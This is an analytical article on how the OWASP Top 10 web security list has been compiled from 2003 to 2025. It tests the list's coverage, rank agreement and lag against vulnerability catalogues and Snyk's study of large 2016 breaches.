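# Did ranked vulnerability lists predict real exploitation, and what does that imply for AI risk taxonomies?

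## Ranked lists, vulnerability records and what counts as prediction

The OWASP Top 10 ranks the most serious security risks in web applications, the programs behind websites and online services. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance for software developers. The list first appeared in 2003. Its eighth edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), ranks broken access control (users reaching data or functions that should be closed to them) first and the mishandling of errors tenth.

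The format has since spread to artificial intelligence. OWASP publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models and another list for AI agents. Academics sort AI risks into taxonomies, and in 2026 researchers asked 272 experts to rank 24 AI risks. These newer lists have little history to check them against, while the web list has more than twenty years.

OWASP presents the Top 10 as a way to raise awareness, not as a forecast. OWASP (2013) stated that goal, and OWASP's advice on using the 2021 edition calls the list "primarily an awareness document" and the "bare minimum" for anyone who wants a coding or testing standard. Many organisations treat it as a standard anyway, as OWASP (2017) acknowledged. Andrew van der Stock, one of the project's leaders, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that the 2007 edition opened with a request not to use it that way. In the same interview,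 van der Stock described the entries as "the places you're most likely to get mugged in", which is a claim about likelihood. OWASP's stated aim is still awareness, so the list could predict attacks badly and still teach developers what OWASP wants them to learn. Testing its predictions is reasonable, though, because a company that spends its testing budget on ten items is assuming that attackers will use those ten.

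### One flaw, followed through the catalogues

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer to send files to one another. In 2023 its web application had a flaw that let an attacker without an account access the product's database.

That flaw is a vulnerability, a specific fault in a specific product that an attacker could use. The type of fault is called a weakness, and this one is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* breaks the weakness into steps. The program reads some input, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, pastes it into the text of a query and sends the query to the database server. If the input contains SQL of its own, the server runs the attacker's commands as though they came from the program. Official definitions have not always distinguished vulnerabilities from weaknesses. The CVE Program now defines a vulnerability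 as a flaw "resulting from a weakness", whereas an older definition reproduced by NVD calls a vulnerability a weakness.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. A CVE entry does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw, that is, used it in an actual attack. But attackers were exploiting the MOVEit flaw before it was catalogued as CVE-2023-34362. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details to CVE records, is titled *CVE-2023-34362*, is dated 2 June 2023, and notes exploitation in May and June.

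CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is the matching catalogue of weakness types. *CVE-2023-34362*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the flaw's type as CWE-89, SQL injection. CWE entries range from the very abstract, such as "Incorrect Calculation", to narrow variants tied to a technology. OWASP's categories are broader than most CWE entries. Its "Injection" category covers 38 of them, including SQL injection.

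CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. Tenable's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023) lists a flaw that scores 9.8 under version 3.1 because an attack works over a network, needs no special conditions, account or user action, and does heavy damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data. Ease of attack contributes 3.9 points and damage 5.9. This score does not depend on whether anyone has ever used the flaw.

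The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists vulnerabilities for which CISA has evidence of exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. CISA added the MOVEit flaw to KEV on 2 June 2023 and noted its use in ransomware campaigns. Tenable's page on the flaw, last updated in June 2026, shows an EPSS score of 0.99934. A high score three years after the attacks is not evidence that the model predicted them.

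### Four kinds of evidence

People arguing about whether a list "matches reality" often mix up four kinds of record: flaws testers find, flaws someone discloses, flaws attackers exploit, and breaches that do serious harm.

Security companies produce the testing record by examining customers' software with automated scanners and human testers. For the 2025 Top 10, contributors gave OWASP results from more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP counted the share of applications with at least one instance of a weakness, so an application with four instances counted the same as one with 4,000. These data show how common a weakness is, among those for which tests exist, but they don't record attacks and so can't show which flaws attackers would choose to exploit. OWASP acknowledges that years may pass before testers can reliably detect a new weakness at scale, and that some risks may never appear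 in the data. Software supply chain failures, which enter through third-party components or build systems, had the fewest occurrences in the 2025 data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. OWASP describes SQL injection, the weakness behind the MOVEit attacks, as low in frequency and high in impact.

CVE is a catalogue of disclosed flaws that the non-profit MITRE launched in 1999 with US government sponsorship. More than 460 organisations can now assign its identifiers, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older set of rules, flaws that their finders intend to keep private get no identifier, and flaws that exist only on one site or in one online service are subject to a separate test. This matters a good deal for a list about web applications, because much web code runs on a single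 company's servers, and a flaw in a bank's own website may never enter the catalogue.

The number of disclosures also depends on how hard people look. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November 2026, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. A weakness can therefore rise in a ranking by CVE count because a new tool is good at finding it. VulnCheck estimates that only about 1.4% of the flaws are ever exploited, and that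 the figure for those discovered by AI was about 1%, as Poireault (2026) reported in July in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

The disclosure record has recently become longer and less detailed. Comparing it with a list of weaknesses requires a weakness type for each entry. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo, 2024) reports that even in 2023 about 15% of entries lacked the information to identify one. After submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, stopped trying to add details to every entry (NIST, 2026). From 15 April 2026 it gives priority to vulnerabilities that are listed in KEV, affect software that federal agencies use, or affect software the government has defined as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). Because KEV entries are known to have been exploited,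 any count of weaknesses limited to the entries NVD has analysed will over-represent exploited ones, regardless of which list is being tested.

Several catalogues track exploited vulnerabilities, and their totals differ. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, after 127 in the whole of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges KEV with European and commercial catalogues, lists 674 for eight months of 2026. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Google's figure covers vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited in the period, whereas the scoreboard counts every vulnerability that a catalogue listed for the first time, whatever its age. The scoreboard also dates each vulnerability by its listing, though exploitation may have begun long before.

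None of these catalogues can include an attack that nobody noticed. Mell and colleagues point out that the data needed to measure exploitation directly are not public. EPSS, which they use as a substitute, is trained mainly on data from sensors that monitor network traffic, which may miss attacks visible only on the machine under attack. KEV also cannot include a flaw that has no CVE identifier.

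There is no single register of breaches. Victims notify regulators where the law requires it, firms that investigate break-ins keep case files, and insurers keep records of claims. These records come closest to what people want a risk list to be about, but they are the vaguest on causes. A notice to customers usually describes the data lost but seldom the weakness that let the attacker in. Many breaches begin with a stolen password or a deceptive email and involve no software flaw. Breach records also include the scale of the harm, which the other records lack. The MOVEit flaw, for example, has one entry in CVE and one in KEV, regardless of how many organisations lost data through it.

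### Coverage, rank agreement and lag

Coverage is the share of real failures that fall into any category on a list. It is the easiest of the three tests to pass, because a list can cover more failures by using broader categories. The ten categories of the 2025 web list contain 248 of the 968 entries then in CWE, and adding an "everything else" category would cover the rest. High coverage is therefore meaningful only when the categories are narrow enough to act on.

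Rank agreement is how closely the list's order matches the order given by recorded failures. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares places and ignores the amounts behind them. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's places in the two orders and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

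Suppose a town publishes a ranked list of five ways in which burglars enter houses, and the police then record 100 burglaries.

| Way in | Place on the list | Burglaries | Place by burglaries | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 1 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Skylight | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Ground-floor window | 3 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Back door | 4 | 40 | 1 | 9 |
| Garage | 5 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Every burglary fits an entry, so coverage is 100%. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. A householder who secured only the top two entries would have blocked the route used in 30 of the 100 burglaries. Securing two entries chosen at random would have blocked the route in 40 on average, and securing the best two would have blocked it in 65.

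This test is weak for short lists. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders score 0.9 or more against any given ranking, so a list of five has to be nearly perfect before luck is an unlikely explanation. A list of ten still needs a score of about 0.56. A high score can also be misleading. Mell and colleagues compared the number of CVE entries for each of 130 common weaknesses with the estimated probability that attackers would exploit at least one of those entries within 30 days, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But the probability rises almost vertically up to about 300 entries and then stays nearly flat to beyond 23,000, so in that flat range, having ten times as many entries may make no practical difference. The order also doesn't always hold, since one weakness with 19 entries had an average probability of 0.51 and another with 97 had 0.41.

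Both tests assume that somebody has sorted the failures into the list's categories, and people sort differently. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sorters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two clerks each sort the 100 burglary reports and arrive at the totals in the table. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have matched on 27.5% of reports (0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05²). If they match on 70%, kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.70 − 0.275)/(1 − 0.275), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance is largest when one category dominates. Two clerks who each put 90% of reports in the same category, and who agree on 90% of them, have a kappa of only 0.44. When kappa is low, part of any mismatch between a list and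 a record may come from the sorting.

A list can count as a prediction only of failures that come after it. Agreement with earlier data shows only that the list describes the past. The record of failures should also be independent of the list, which is not always true for the web Top 10. OWASP takes its exploitability and impact figures from the CVSS scores of CVE entries, so some agreement with any measure based on the same scores is built in. A warning can also look mistaken because defenders heeded it and fixed the problem, so that few failures followed. This defence effect is easier to claim than to demonstrate. OWASP suggests something like it for authentication failures, which standard login frameworks appear to be making less common.

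Lag is the time between a type of failure becoming common and its rank on a list reflecting that. Analysts need to define "common" before measuring lag, since otherwise they can shift the starting date until the list looks prompt or late. The publishing schedule adds to the lag. Editions of the web Top 10 came out in 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, so a weakness that becomes common just after one edition may now wait four years for the next, even if OWASP notices it within a week. Lag can also be negative, when a list includes a type of failure before it becomes common. OWASP lets practitioners vote up to two entries onto the list that the testing data would not have put there, and some of those entries may be early in this way.

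## How the web Top 10 has been compiled, 2003 to 2025

OWASP has repeatedly changed how it chooses and orders the ten entries. It began with expert opinion, turned to counts of disclosed flaws in 2007, scored risks with a formula from 2010, and has since relied increasingly on the share of tested applications that contain each flaw. In its accounts of these methods, OWASP never lists records of attacks among the data that set the order. If the list matches real attacks, it is because attackers happen to use the flaws that testers often find or that experts worry about.

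### Opinion, then CVE counts: 2003 to 2007

The first edition came out in January 2003. In a press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) quoted the project's chair, Mark Curphey, as saying the aim was to "capture our collective wisdom". It is unclear how much data went into that edition. OWASP's *Top 10 2013/ProjectMethodology*, a wiki page from a decade later, says the first version started from MITRE's CVE data. But in background notes to the second edition, OWASP (2004) wrote that there were "simply no reliable sources of statistics" on web application security and that none were likely soon. Those notes probably deserve more weight because OWASP wrote them at the time.

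OWASP numbered the entries in the 2004 list from 1 to 10 but explained that they were "not in any particular order", because it would be almost impossible to work out which carried the most risk overall. A comparison with real exploitation can therefore test only the list's coverage.

OWASP (2007) described a much simpler method, which was to distil ten web application issues from MITRE's 2006 figures on CVE entries, sorted by type of flaw. According to MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, those figures covered 95% of the catalogue's primary data sources, and MITRE had not achieved that coverage for earlier years. OWASP printed MITRE's rank beside each of its own entries, so readers can check how closely its list followed MITRE's counts.

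The top of the list closely followed MITRE's ranking. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a hostile script in another visitor's browser, came first in both. Injection was second and malicious file execution third. OWASP removed buffer overflows, which MITRE had ranked fourth, because they mainly affect programs written in C and C++.

OWASP relied on judgement for the lower entries. Cross-site request forgery, which makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, ranked 36th in the raw data. OWASP put it fifth, arguing that it was dangerous and more common than the count suggested. Yet OWASP dropped insecure configuration, which ranked 29th, saying that MITRE's ranking did not allow its inclusion. The treatment of cryptography is also confusing, because OWASP gives both cryptography entries a raw rank of 8 in its table but denies in the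 text that the raw data put them eighth and ninth.

For the ten entries in the 2007 edition, the Spearman correlation between OWASP's order and MITRE's is 0.76, or 0.92 without request forgery. The edition was therefore largely a summary of what researchers had disclosed the year before, with one prominent warning, request forgery, added by hand. OWASP acknowledged a bias towards researchers' discoveries but argued, without giving figures, that the pattern of discovery resembled actual attacks, especially those by unskilled attackers.

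### Scoring risk without the attacker: 2010 and 2013

In 2010 OWASP stopped ranking by frequency alone and began to estimate risk. It rated each entry on four factors:

- exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use the flaw
- prevalence, or how common the flaw is
- detectability, or how easily someone could find it
- technical impact, or how much damage would follow

It averaged the first three to get a likelihood and multiplied that by the impact. The worst rating was 1 and the mildest was 3, so the lowest product ranked first.

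OWASP rated injection 1 for exploitability, 2 for prevalence, 2 for detectability and 1 for impact, which gives a score of (1 + 2 + 2)/3 × 1 = 1.67. Cross-site scripting was so widespread that OWASP gave it a special prevalence value of 0. OWASP rated it 2 for exploitability, 1 for detectability and 2 for impact, so its score was (2 + 0 + 1)/3 × 2 = 2. Injection moved ahead with the lower score, despite being less common, because OWASP judged its damage to be greater.

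The formula reproduces the published order of all ten entries, except where scores tie. Eight entries are tied, with two scoring 2, three scoring 2.67 and three scoring 4. Something other than the formula must have settled the order within each of these groups.

Only the prevalence ratings came from data, and the other three came from what OWASP called "professional opinion". Four organisations supplied prevalence figures for the 2010 edition, including MITRE, whose CVE counts had shaped the previous edition. For 2013, OWASP had eight datasets from seven security firms, covering more than 500,000 vulnerabilities in thousands of applications. It ranked the flaws within each supplier's data and then combined the rankings. OWASP also sometimes used professional opinion to adjust the list. For example, it gave vulnerable software components their own entry in 2013.

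On a three-step scale, one changed rating could move an entry several places. OWASP's *Top 10 2013-Details About Risk Factors* (2013) raised the prevalence of authentication flaws from "common" to "widespread". That cut their score from 2 to 1.67 and, because lower scores ranked higher, moved them past cross-site scripting into second place. OWASP thought the data had probably changed because testers were looking harder, not because the flaws had become more common. Cross-site request forgery dropped from "widespread" to "common" and fell from fifth to eighth. OWASP believed that six years on the list had prompted organisations and framework developers to deal with it. That would be a defence effect, but OWASP did not test the explanation.

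According to OWASP's *Top 10 2013-Note About Risks* (2013), the formula also does not account for "the likelihood of the threat agent", meaning how likely anyone is to attack. OWASP said this factor could significantly change the chance of an attacker finding and exploiting a particular flaw, but left it out because it couldn't know who might attack a given organisation. It later gave the example of a public interest group using software for public information and a health system using the same software for medical records.

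Omitting this factor is reasonable in advice to a single organisation, which can fill it in for itself. But it means that "likelihood" in these editions is the likelihood that a flaw exists, that someone can find it and that an attack would work. It does not include whether attackers in general prefer one type of flaw to another, which records of attacks could have helped to estimate. The OWASP methodology page lists a database of web hacking incidents and several companies' attack reports, but only as sources that the project might consider in future.

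### The 2017 data call and survey

Combining test results from different firms had always been awkward, because automated tools report every instance of a flaw, while human testers tend to report it once with examples. Counting instances therefore gives the tools' results far more weight. For 2017, OWASP instead used the incidence rate, the percentage of applications in a dataset with at least one instance of a given flaw.

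OWASP had publicly called for data in May 2016 and eventually received more than 40 submissions. Many contained only the older kind of count, so OWASP used data from 23 contributors, covering about 114,000 applications. Some datasets implied that more than 100% of applications had a flaw, and OWASP cut those figures to 100%.

OWASP converted incidence into a prevalence rating from 1 to 3 and put that through the same formula as before, now with 3 as the worst rating. Security misconfiguration, meaning unsafe settings, had the worst rating on all three likelihood factors, but OWASP rated its impact as moderate, so it scored 3 × 2 = 6 and came sixth. Injection was less prevalent but had a severe impact, and it came first with a score of 8.

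OWASP has given conflicting accounts of how the other ratings were produced. The 2017 edition states in one place that the team calculated them by analysing CVE entries, and in another that they were "consensus estimates". Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, recalled on the list's website in 2021 that four members had "used decades of experience to agree" on them. If Glas is right, the ratings for three of the four factors were still expert opinion.

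The edition also introduced a formal survey. OWASP gathered candidates that had narrowly missed the list or had come up in comments on a disputed first draft, and asked respondents to rank the four they most wanted included. It received 516 responses between 2 August and 18 September 2017. Exposure of private information ranked first and cryptographic failures second, but OWASP judged that an existing entry on sensitive data covered both. The list also already covered the fourth choice. The two new places went to the third choice, insecure deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from data an attacker may have altered), and the fifth, insufficient logging and monitoring.

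Cross-site request forgery, which testers found in only 5% of applications, dropped off the list. Unvalidated redirects, which are links that an attacker can use to send visitors to a malicious site, also dropped off, although testers found them in about 8% of applications.

### Incidence takes over: 2021

Before 2021, OWASP had collected data on only about 30 weaknesses. For the 2021 list, it asked contributors for everything they tested for and received data on almost 400. The data came from thirteen contributors and covered 515,000 applications, not counting retests.

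The larger dataset didn't produce a usable list by itself. Glas published a hypothetical top ten of individual weaknesses, which began with "Reachable Assertion" and "Divide by Zero", two programming errors that few people would teach first in a training course. The team therefore spent months sorting weaknesses into groups of between one and 40 and, in Glas's words, "finally stopped". The scores now depended less on opinion, but the team used a good deal of it to decide which weaknesses to score together.

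In an insider account, Contrast Security reported that the team agreed to base its research primarily on incidence. DevClass described the result as the eight categories with the highest incidence rates plus input from a survey. The team ranked the categories partly by what OWASP called the "high watermark" of incidence in each, so one very common weakness can raise the rank of a category containing dozens of rare ones.

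The team dropped detectability because it could find no data for it, and replaced the experts' ratings of exploitability and impact with scores calculated from the CVSS scores of CVE entries. The new scores were not always based on evidence. No CVE entries corresponded to the weaknesses under vulnerable and outdated components, so the team gave that category a default score of 5.0 for both exploitability and impact.

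Two categories again entered the list through the survey. Server-side request forgery, which makes a server send requests on an attacker's behalf, ranked first in the survey and tenth on the list. Logging failures ranked third in the survey and ninth on the list. Vulnerable components, which ranked second in the survey, qualified on the data alone.

### The 2025 edition

For 2025, OWASP kept this approach and enlarged the dataset to more than 2.8 million applications and 589 weaknesses. It ranked 12 categories from the data, then filled eight of the ten places from that ranking and the other two from a survey of practitioners. In *OWASP updates Top 10 list, supply chain risks now top concern* (Hipolito, 2025), Glas defended this combination, arguing that a purely data-driven list would be inaccurate because it would reflect only the past.

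The survey had less than half as many respondents as the 2017 one. Kiteworks' *OWASP Top 10 2025* puts the number at 221, and Hipolito reported more than 220. According to OWASP, "exactly 50%" of respondents ranked software supply chain failures first. Half of 221 is not a whole number, so perhaps not everyone answered that question. The other place appears to have gone to logging failures, which OWASP expects will always be under-represented in test data. Mishandling of errors, the new entry in tenth place, also had support in the survey, but Glas said there was enough data for it as well.

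#### How the figures relate to the order

Average incidence does not explain OWASP's order. The four highest-placed categories are, in order, broken access control (3.73%), security misconfiguration (3.00%), supply chain failures (5.19%) and cryptographic failures (3.80%). Ranking these four by average incidence would put supply chain failures first and security misconfiguration last. Gooding (2025) also reported the 5.19% figure, which a proposed correction to OWASP's text would raise to 5.72%.

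The average exploit and impact scores don't explain the order either. OWASP gives broken access control 7.04 for exploit and 3.84 for impact. Supply chain failures had the highest averages in the list for both, and a higher average incidence than access control, but ranked two places below it. No formula that simply rewards higher values on those three averages could produce that result.

The supply chain averages may be unreliable. The category's exploit and impact scores are based on only 11 CVE entries, compared with 32,654 for access control. Its incidence rate covers only applications tested for such flaws, and this testing is difficult. OWASP may well have been right to rank the category third, but the introduction to the 2025 edition mentions a "risk equation" without giving it, so outsiders can't recalculate the order as they can for 2010, 2013 and 2017.

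The 3.73% average incidence that OWASP reports for broken access control is almost certainly an average across the category's 40 individual weaknesses. OWASP describes it as the average share of tested applications with one or more of those weaknesses, but the highest incidence within the category is 20.15%, so at least a fifth of applications must have had one or more. An average across weaknesses depends on which ones the team includes in the category. Two weaknesses found in 10% and 6% of applications average 8%, and adding a third found in 2% lowers the average to 6% without making any application safer.

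#### What the exploit score measures

OWASP's exploit score contains no information about real attacks, although it looks like the part of the method closest to them. For each weakness, OWASP averaged the ease-of-attack part of the CVSS scores for its CVE entries. That part stays the same whether or not anyone attacks, as with the MOVEit flaw.

The average also counts each CVE entry equally, so a flaw in a program with a few dozen users carries as much weight as one in software that half the world's banks run. Two weaknesses that are equally easy to exploit would have the same exploit score even if attackers exploited one every day and ignored the other. Measuring observed exploitation requires a separate source, such as KEV.

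OWASP's arithmetic is also in doubt. It gives the maximum scores under CVSS version 3 as 6.0 for exploitability and 4.0 for impact. The MOVEit flaw scored 3.9 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact, so OWASP has the two limits reversed. That may only be a mistake in the explanation. But the published exploit score for access control, 7.04, is above both limits, so it can't be a plain average of version 3 scores, and OWASP doesn't describe any rescaling.

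### How the categories moved

The table shows each main category's rank in the editions from 2004 to 2025. Two numbers mean OWASP split the category between two entries, and a dash means the category had no entry of its own.

| Category | 2004 (no order) | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | listed | 4, 10 | 4, 8 | 4, 7 | 5 (merged) | 1 | 1 |
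| Injection | listed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | listed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | in injection | in injection |
| Authentication | listed | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Configuration | listed | – | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Cryptography and exposed data | listed | 8, 9 | 7, 9 | 6 (merged) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Components and supply chain | – | – | in configuration | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 (broadened) |
| Cross-site request forgery | – | 5 | 5 | 8 | – | – | – |
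| Logging and monitoring | – | – | – | – | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Server-side request forgery | – | – | – | – | – | 10 | in access control |

The rows do not reliably show trends, because OWASP also changed what the categories covered. Injection fell from first place in 2017 to third in 2021, but OWASP added cross-site scripting to it in 2021, so the third-placed category was broader than the one that had been first. In 2013, OWASP had kept the two separate, explaining that it sometimes did this with related issues to draw attention to each. Server-side request forgery was tenth in 2021 and became part of the first-placed category in 2025, which does not show that its importance rose steeply.

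The access control category has changed at least as much. It was split across two places on the list until OWASP merged them in 2017. By 2025 it contained 40 weaknesses, the maximum OWASP allows, including cross-site request forgery. OWASP ranked it fifth in 2017 and did not rank the 2004 list, which contradicts the Kiteworks page's claim that it has been first since 2003.

Renaming a category can also change what belongs in it. In 2021 OWASP changed "Sensitive Data Exposure" to "Cryptographic Failures" because it wanted to name causes instead of symptoms. Data can leak through an injection attack or a stolen password without any cryptographic failure, so the 2017 name might cover many breaches and the 2021 name only a few of them.

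The categories have also grown, which by itself tends to raise coverage. Half of them now include more than 30 weaknesses each, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026).

One way around these problems is to compare the individual weaknesses in each category instead of the category names, but this is difficult. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, notes that OWASP's 2025 mappings include whole CWE categories and some of the catalogue's most abstract entries. MITRE discourages analysts from classifying vulnerabilities under CWE categories, so a correctly classified flaw may match nothing on OWASP's list until someone decides which broader entry it belongs to.

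## The web Top 10 compared with breach records

Snyk's *Which of the OWASP Top 10 Caused the World’s Biggest Data Breaches?* (2017) compared the 2013 edition of the list with the largest data breaches of 2016 to find out which of the ten entries attackers had used. Snyk sells tools that find known flaws in open-source software. The breaches happened three years after the list came out, so the comparison tests the list as a prediction as well as a description.

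### Fifty large breaches

The security company Gemalto ranked 1,792 breaches from 2016 by severity, taking into account the amount and sensitivity of the data. Snyk reviewed the 82 most severe and found a publicly reported root cause for 50. It defined the root cause as the main flaw that let the attacker in, so each breach counts once even if several flaws contributed.

| 2013 entry | Place on the list | Breaches | Place by breaches | Difference squared |
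|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Broken authentication | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Cross-site scripting | 3 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| Insecure direct object references | 4 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Security misconfiguration | 5 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Sensitive data exposure | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Missing function-level access control | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Components with known vulnerabilities | 9 | 12 | 1 | 64 |
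| Unvalidated redirects | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Not on the list | – | 15 | – | – |

The web Top 10 covered 35 of the 50 breaches with a known cause, or 70%. The other 32 breaches in the top 82 had no known cause. If the list covered none of those 32, its coverage of all 82 would be 43%, and if it covered all of them, 82%.

Most of the breaches outside the list had little to do with web applications. Malware and phishing accounted for four, attacks on Microsoft's remote desktop protocol for three, tampering with equipment such as cash machines for three, and physical theft for two. One involved an insider's login and another a leak by a third party. A web list might have been expected to include only the other two, one involving website scraping and the other passwords stolen from other sites. The list therefore covered about 35 of the 37 breaches that came through a web application.

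Broad categories helped the Top 10 match the breach records. All ten misconfiguration breaches involved a database left open to the internet with no password. One of them exposed the registration data of 93.4 million Mexican voters. Snyk notes that thousands of misconfigurations are possible, so a developer who read only the category heading would not have known to check for open databases first.

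The order of the list did much worse. Entries with equal numbers of breaches share the average of their places, so two entries are at 4.5 and three are at 9. The squared differences total 133.5, and the formula used for the burglary example gives 1 − (6 × 133.5)/990, or 0.19. Correcting for the ties gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.18, far below the value of about 0.56 needed to make luck an unlikely explanation. A randomly shuffled list would do at least as well about three times in ten.

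The first five entries accounted for 18 breaches and the last five for 17. A team that dealt only with the three highest-ranked entries would have addressed the cause of seven breaches. Three entries picked at random would have covered 10.5 on average, and the three with the most breaches would have covered 26.

### How far the result depends on the method

#### Missing kinds of attack

Cross-site scripting was third on the list but caused none of the breaches. Snyk notes that its sample may explain this, because the index ranks large thefts of data from organisations, whereas cross-site scripting and request forgery mostly harm individual users. The absence of breaches from these two entries is therefore weak evidence that attackers ignored them. But leaving both out raises the correlation only to 0.20, so this sampling bias does not explain the poor match.

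#### The components entry

Components with known vulnerabilities ranked ninth on the list but first among the breaches, and this entry accounts for almost half of the total squared difference between the two rankings. The correlation for the other nine entries is 0.49.

This entry also overlaps with the others, because most entries name a type of flaw, while this one describes how the flaw got into the application, through third-party code that nobody had updated. The breach of the Ubuntu forums, which exposed the details of 2 million users, came through a known SQL injection flaw in an unpatched add-on. Snyk filed it under components, but it could equally have gone under injection, which was first on the list.

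Much of the apparent failure of OWASP's ranking could come from how the breaches were classified. If half of the twelve component breaches were injection attacks, reclassifying them as injection would raise the correlation to 0.35. If all twelve were, it would rise to 0.63, which is respectable for a list of ten. The second case is extreme, though, and Snyk names the underlying weakness in only one of the three component breaches it describes.

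The twelve breaches were not very independent of one another either. Nine involved forum software, and six of those involved old versions of one product, vBulletin. If those six were counted as one event, the components category would have seven breaches, fewer than misconfiguration.

#### Root causes and contributing causes

Counting only root causes also favours some entries over others. Sensitive data exposure, such as storing passwords without proper encryption, was the root cause of three breaches but was present in 26. It was rarely how attackers got in, but it made many of the breaches worse. A ranking by presence would put it first, while OWASP ranked it sixth.

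#### Sources, totals and interests

Snyk took the causes of the breaches from press reports, security research and social media posts. It warns that most of these sources had no direct contact with the victims or the attackers and could be wrong. It published its sources in a spreadsheet, so others could check them.

Some of its totals are inconsistent. The causes outside the list add up to 16 breaches, not 15, and their share is given as both 30% and 32%. Misconfiguration is listed as the root cause of ten breaches in one passage and nine in another. These errors are too small to change which two entries come first.

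The company's commercial interest is a more serious concern, because its main finding was that vulnerable components deserved more attention, and it sells a product for finding them. It says its daily work had already led it to suspect this. A vendor with that expectation might be quicker to classify an ambiguous case under components. The finding has held up fairly well, though, since OWASP later moved vulnerable components up the list.

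### OWASP's defence

Snyk ended its study by urging OWASP to treat attackers' behaviour, which the 2013 rating method left out, as an essential factor. OWASP had already told organisations in 2013 that the list's purpose was "not to do this risk analysis for you". OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017), published after Snyk's study, repeats that caveat almost word for word.

This is a good defence against the charge that the list failed at its own task, since OWASP never claimed to measure what attackers do. Snyk partly agrees, comparing the list to advice to lock the windows, which is sensible even if no local burglar has come in through one. But if 90% of burglars come through the front door, a householder would want to know that before deciding what to fix first.

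The defence is a weaker justification for the numbering. OWASP's *Top 10 2013 Risk* (2013) describes the list as identifying the most serious risks for "a broad array of organizations", so attackers' general habits are relevant to its order. A team that works through the list in order is relying on information about those habits, which OWASP left out.

### The "Real-World Top 10"

Shannon Lietz, who led security for software development at the financial software company Intuit, made a more drastic criticism in 2018. In *Exploring the Real-World Application Security Top 10*, a talk at that year's RSA security conference, Lietz proposed running a honeypot (a decoy system that attracts and records attacks) for a year to see what attackers did. Vumetric's *Real-World Application Security* (2018), a notice from April, describes the result as the ten techniques attackers used most against Intuit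 and says they differed markedly from OWASP's ten.

Lietz then worked with James Wickett, head of research at Signal Sciences, a company that sold protection for web applications. They presented a "Real-World Top 10" at a conference for software teams that autumn. *Comparing the OWASP Top 10 to the Real-World Top 10* (Chickowski, 2018) reported Wickett's finding that only about 5% to 10% of attacks targeted vulnerabilities on the OWASP list. He took this figure from Signal Sciences' own statistics. To build their alternative list, he and Lietz combined those statistics with honeypot data, findings from security researchers and other records, two petabytes in all.

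The 5% to 10% figure counts attacks, whereas the 70% coverage in Snyk's study counts successful breaches, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Much attack traffic is automated probing. Rapid7's *What's Going on in Production Application Security 2018* (2018) analyzed 316 million incidents involving web applications on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and found that most of the attacks were scans for vulnerabilities.

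If an attacker's scanner makes 950 requests looking for forgotten login pages, and then 50 that exploit an SQL injection flaw to copy the customer database, only 5% of the attack traffic targets a flaw on the list, but that flaw accounts for all of the stolen data. A count of attempts can therefore show what defenders will see in their logs, but not which flaws lead to serious harm.

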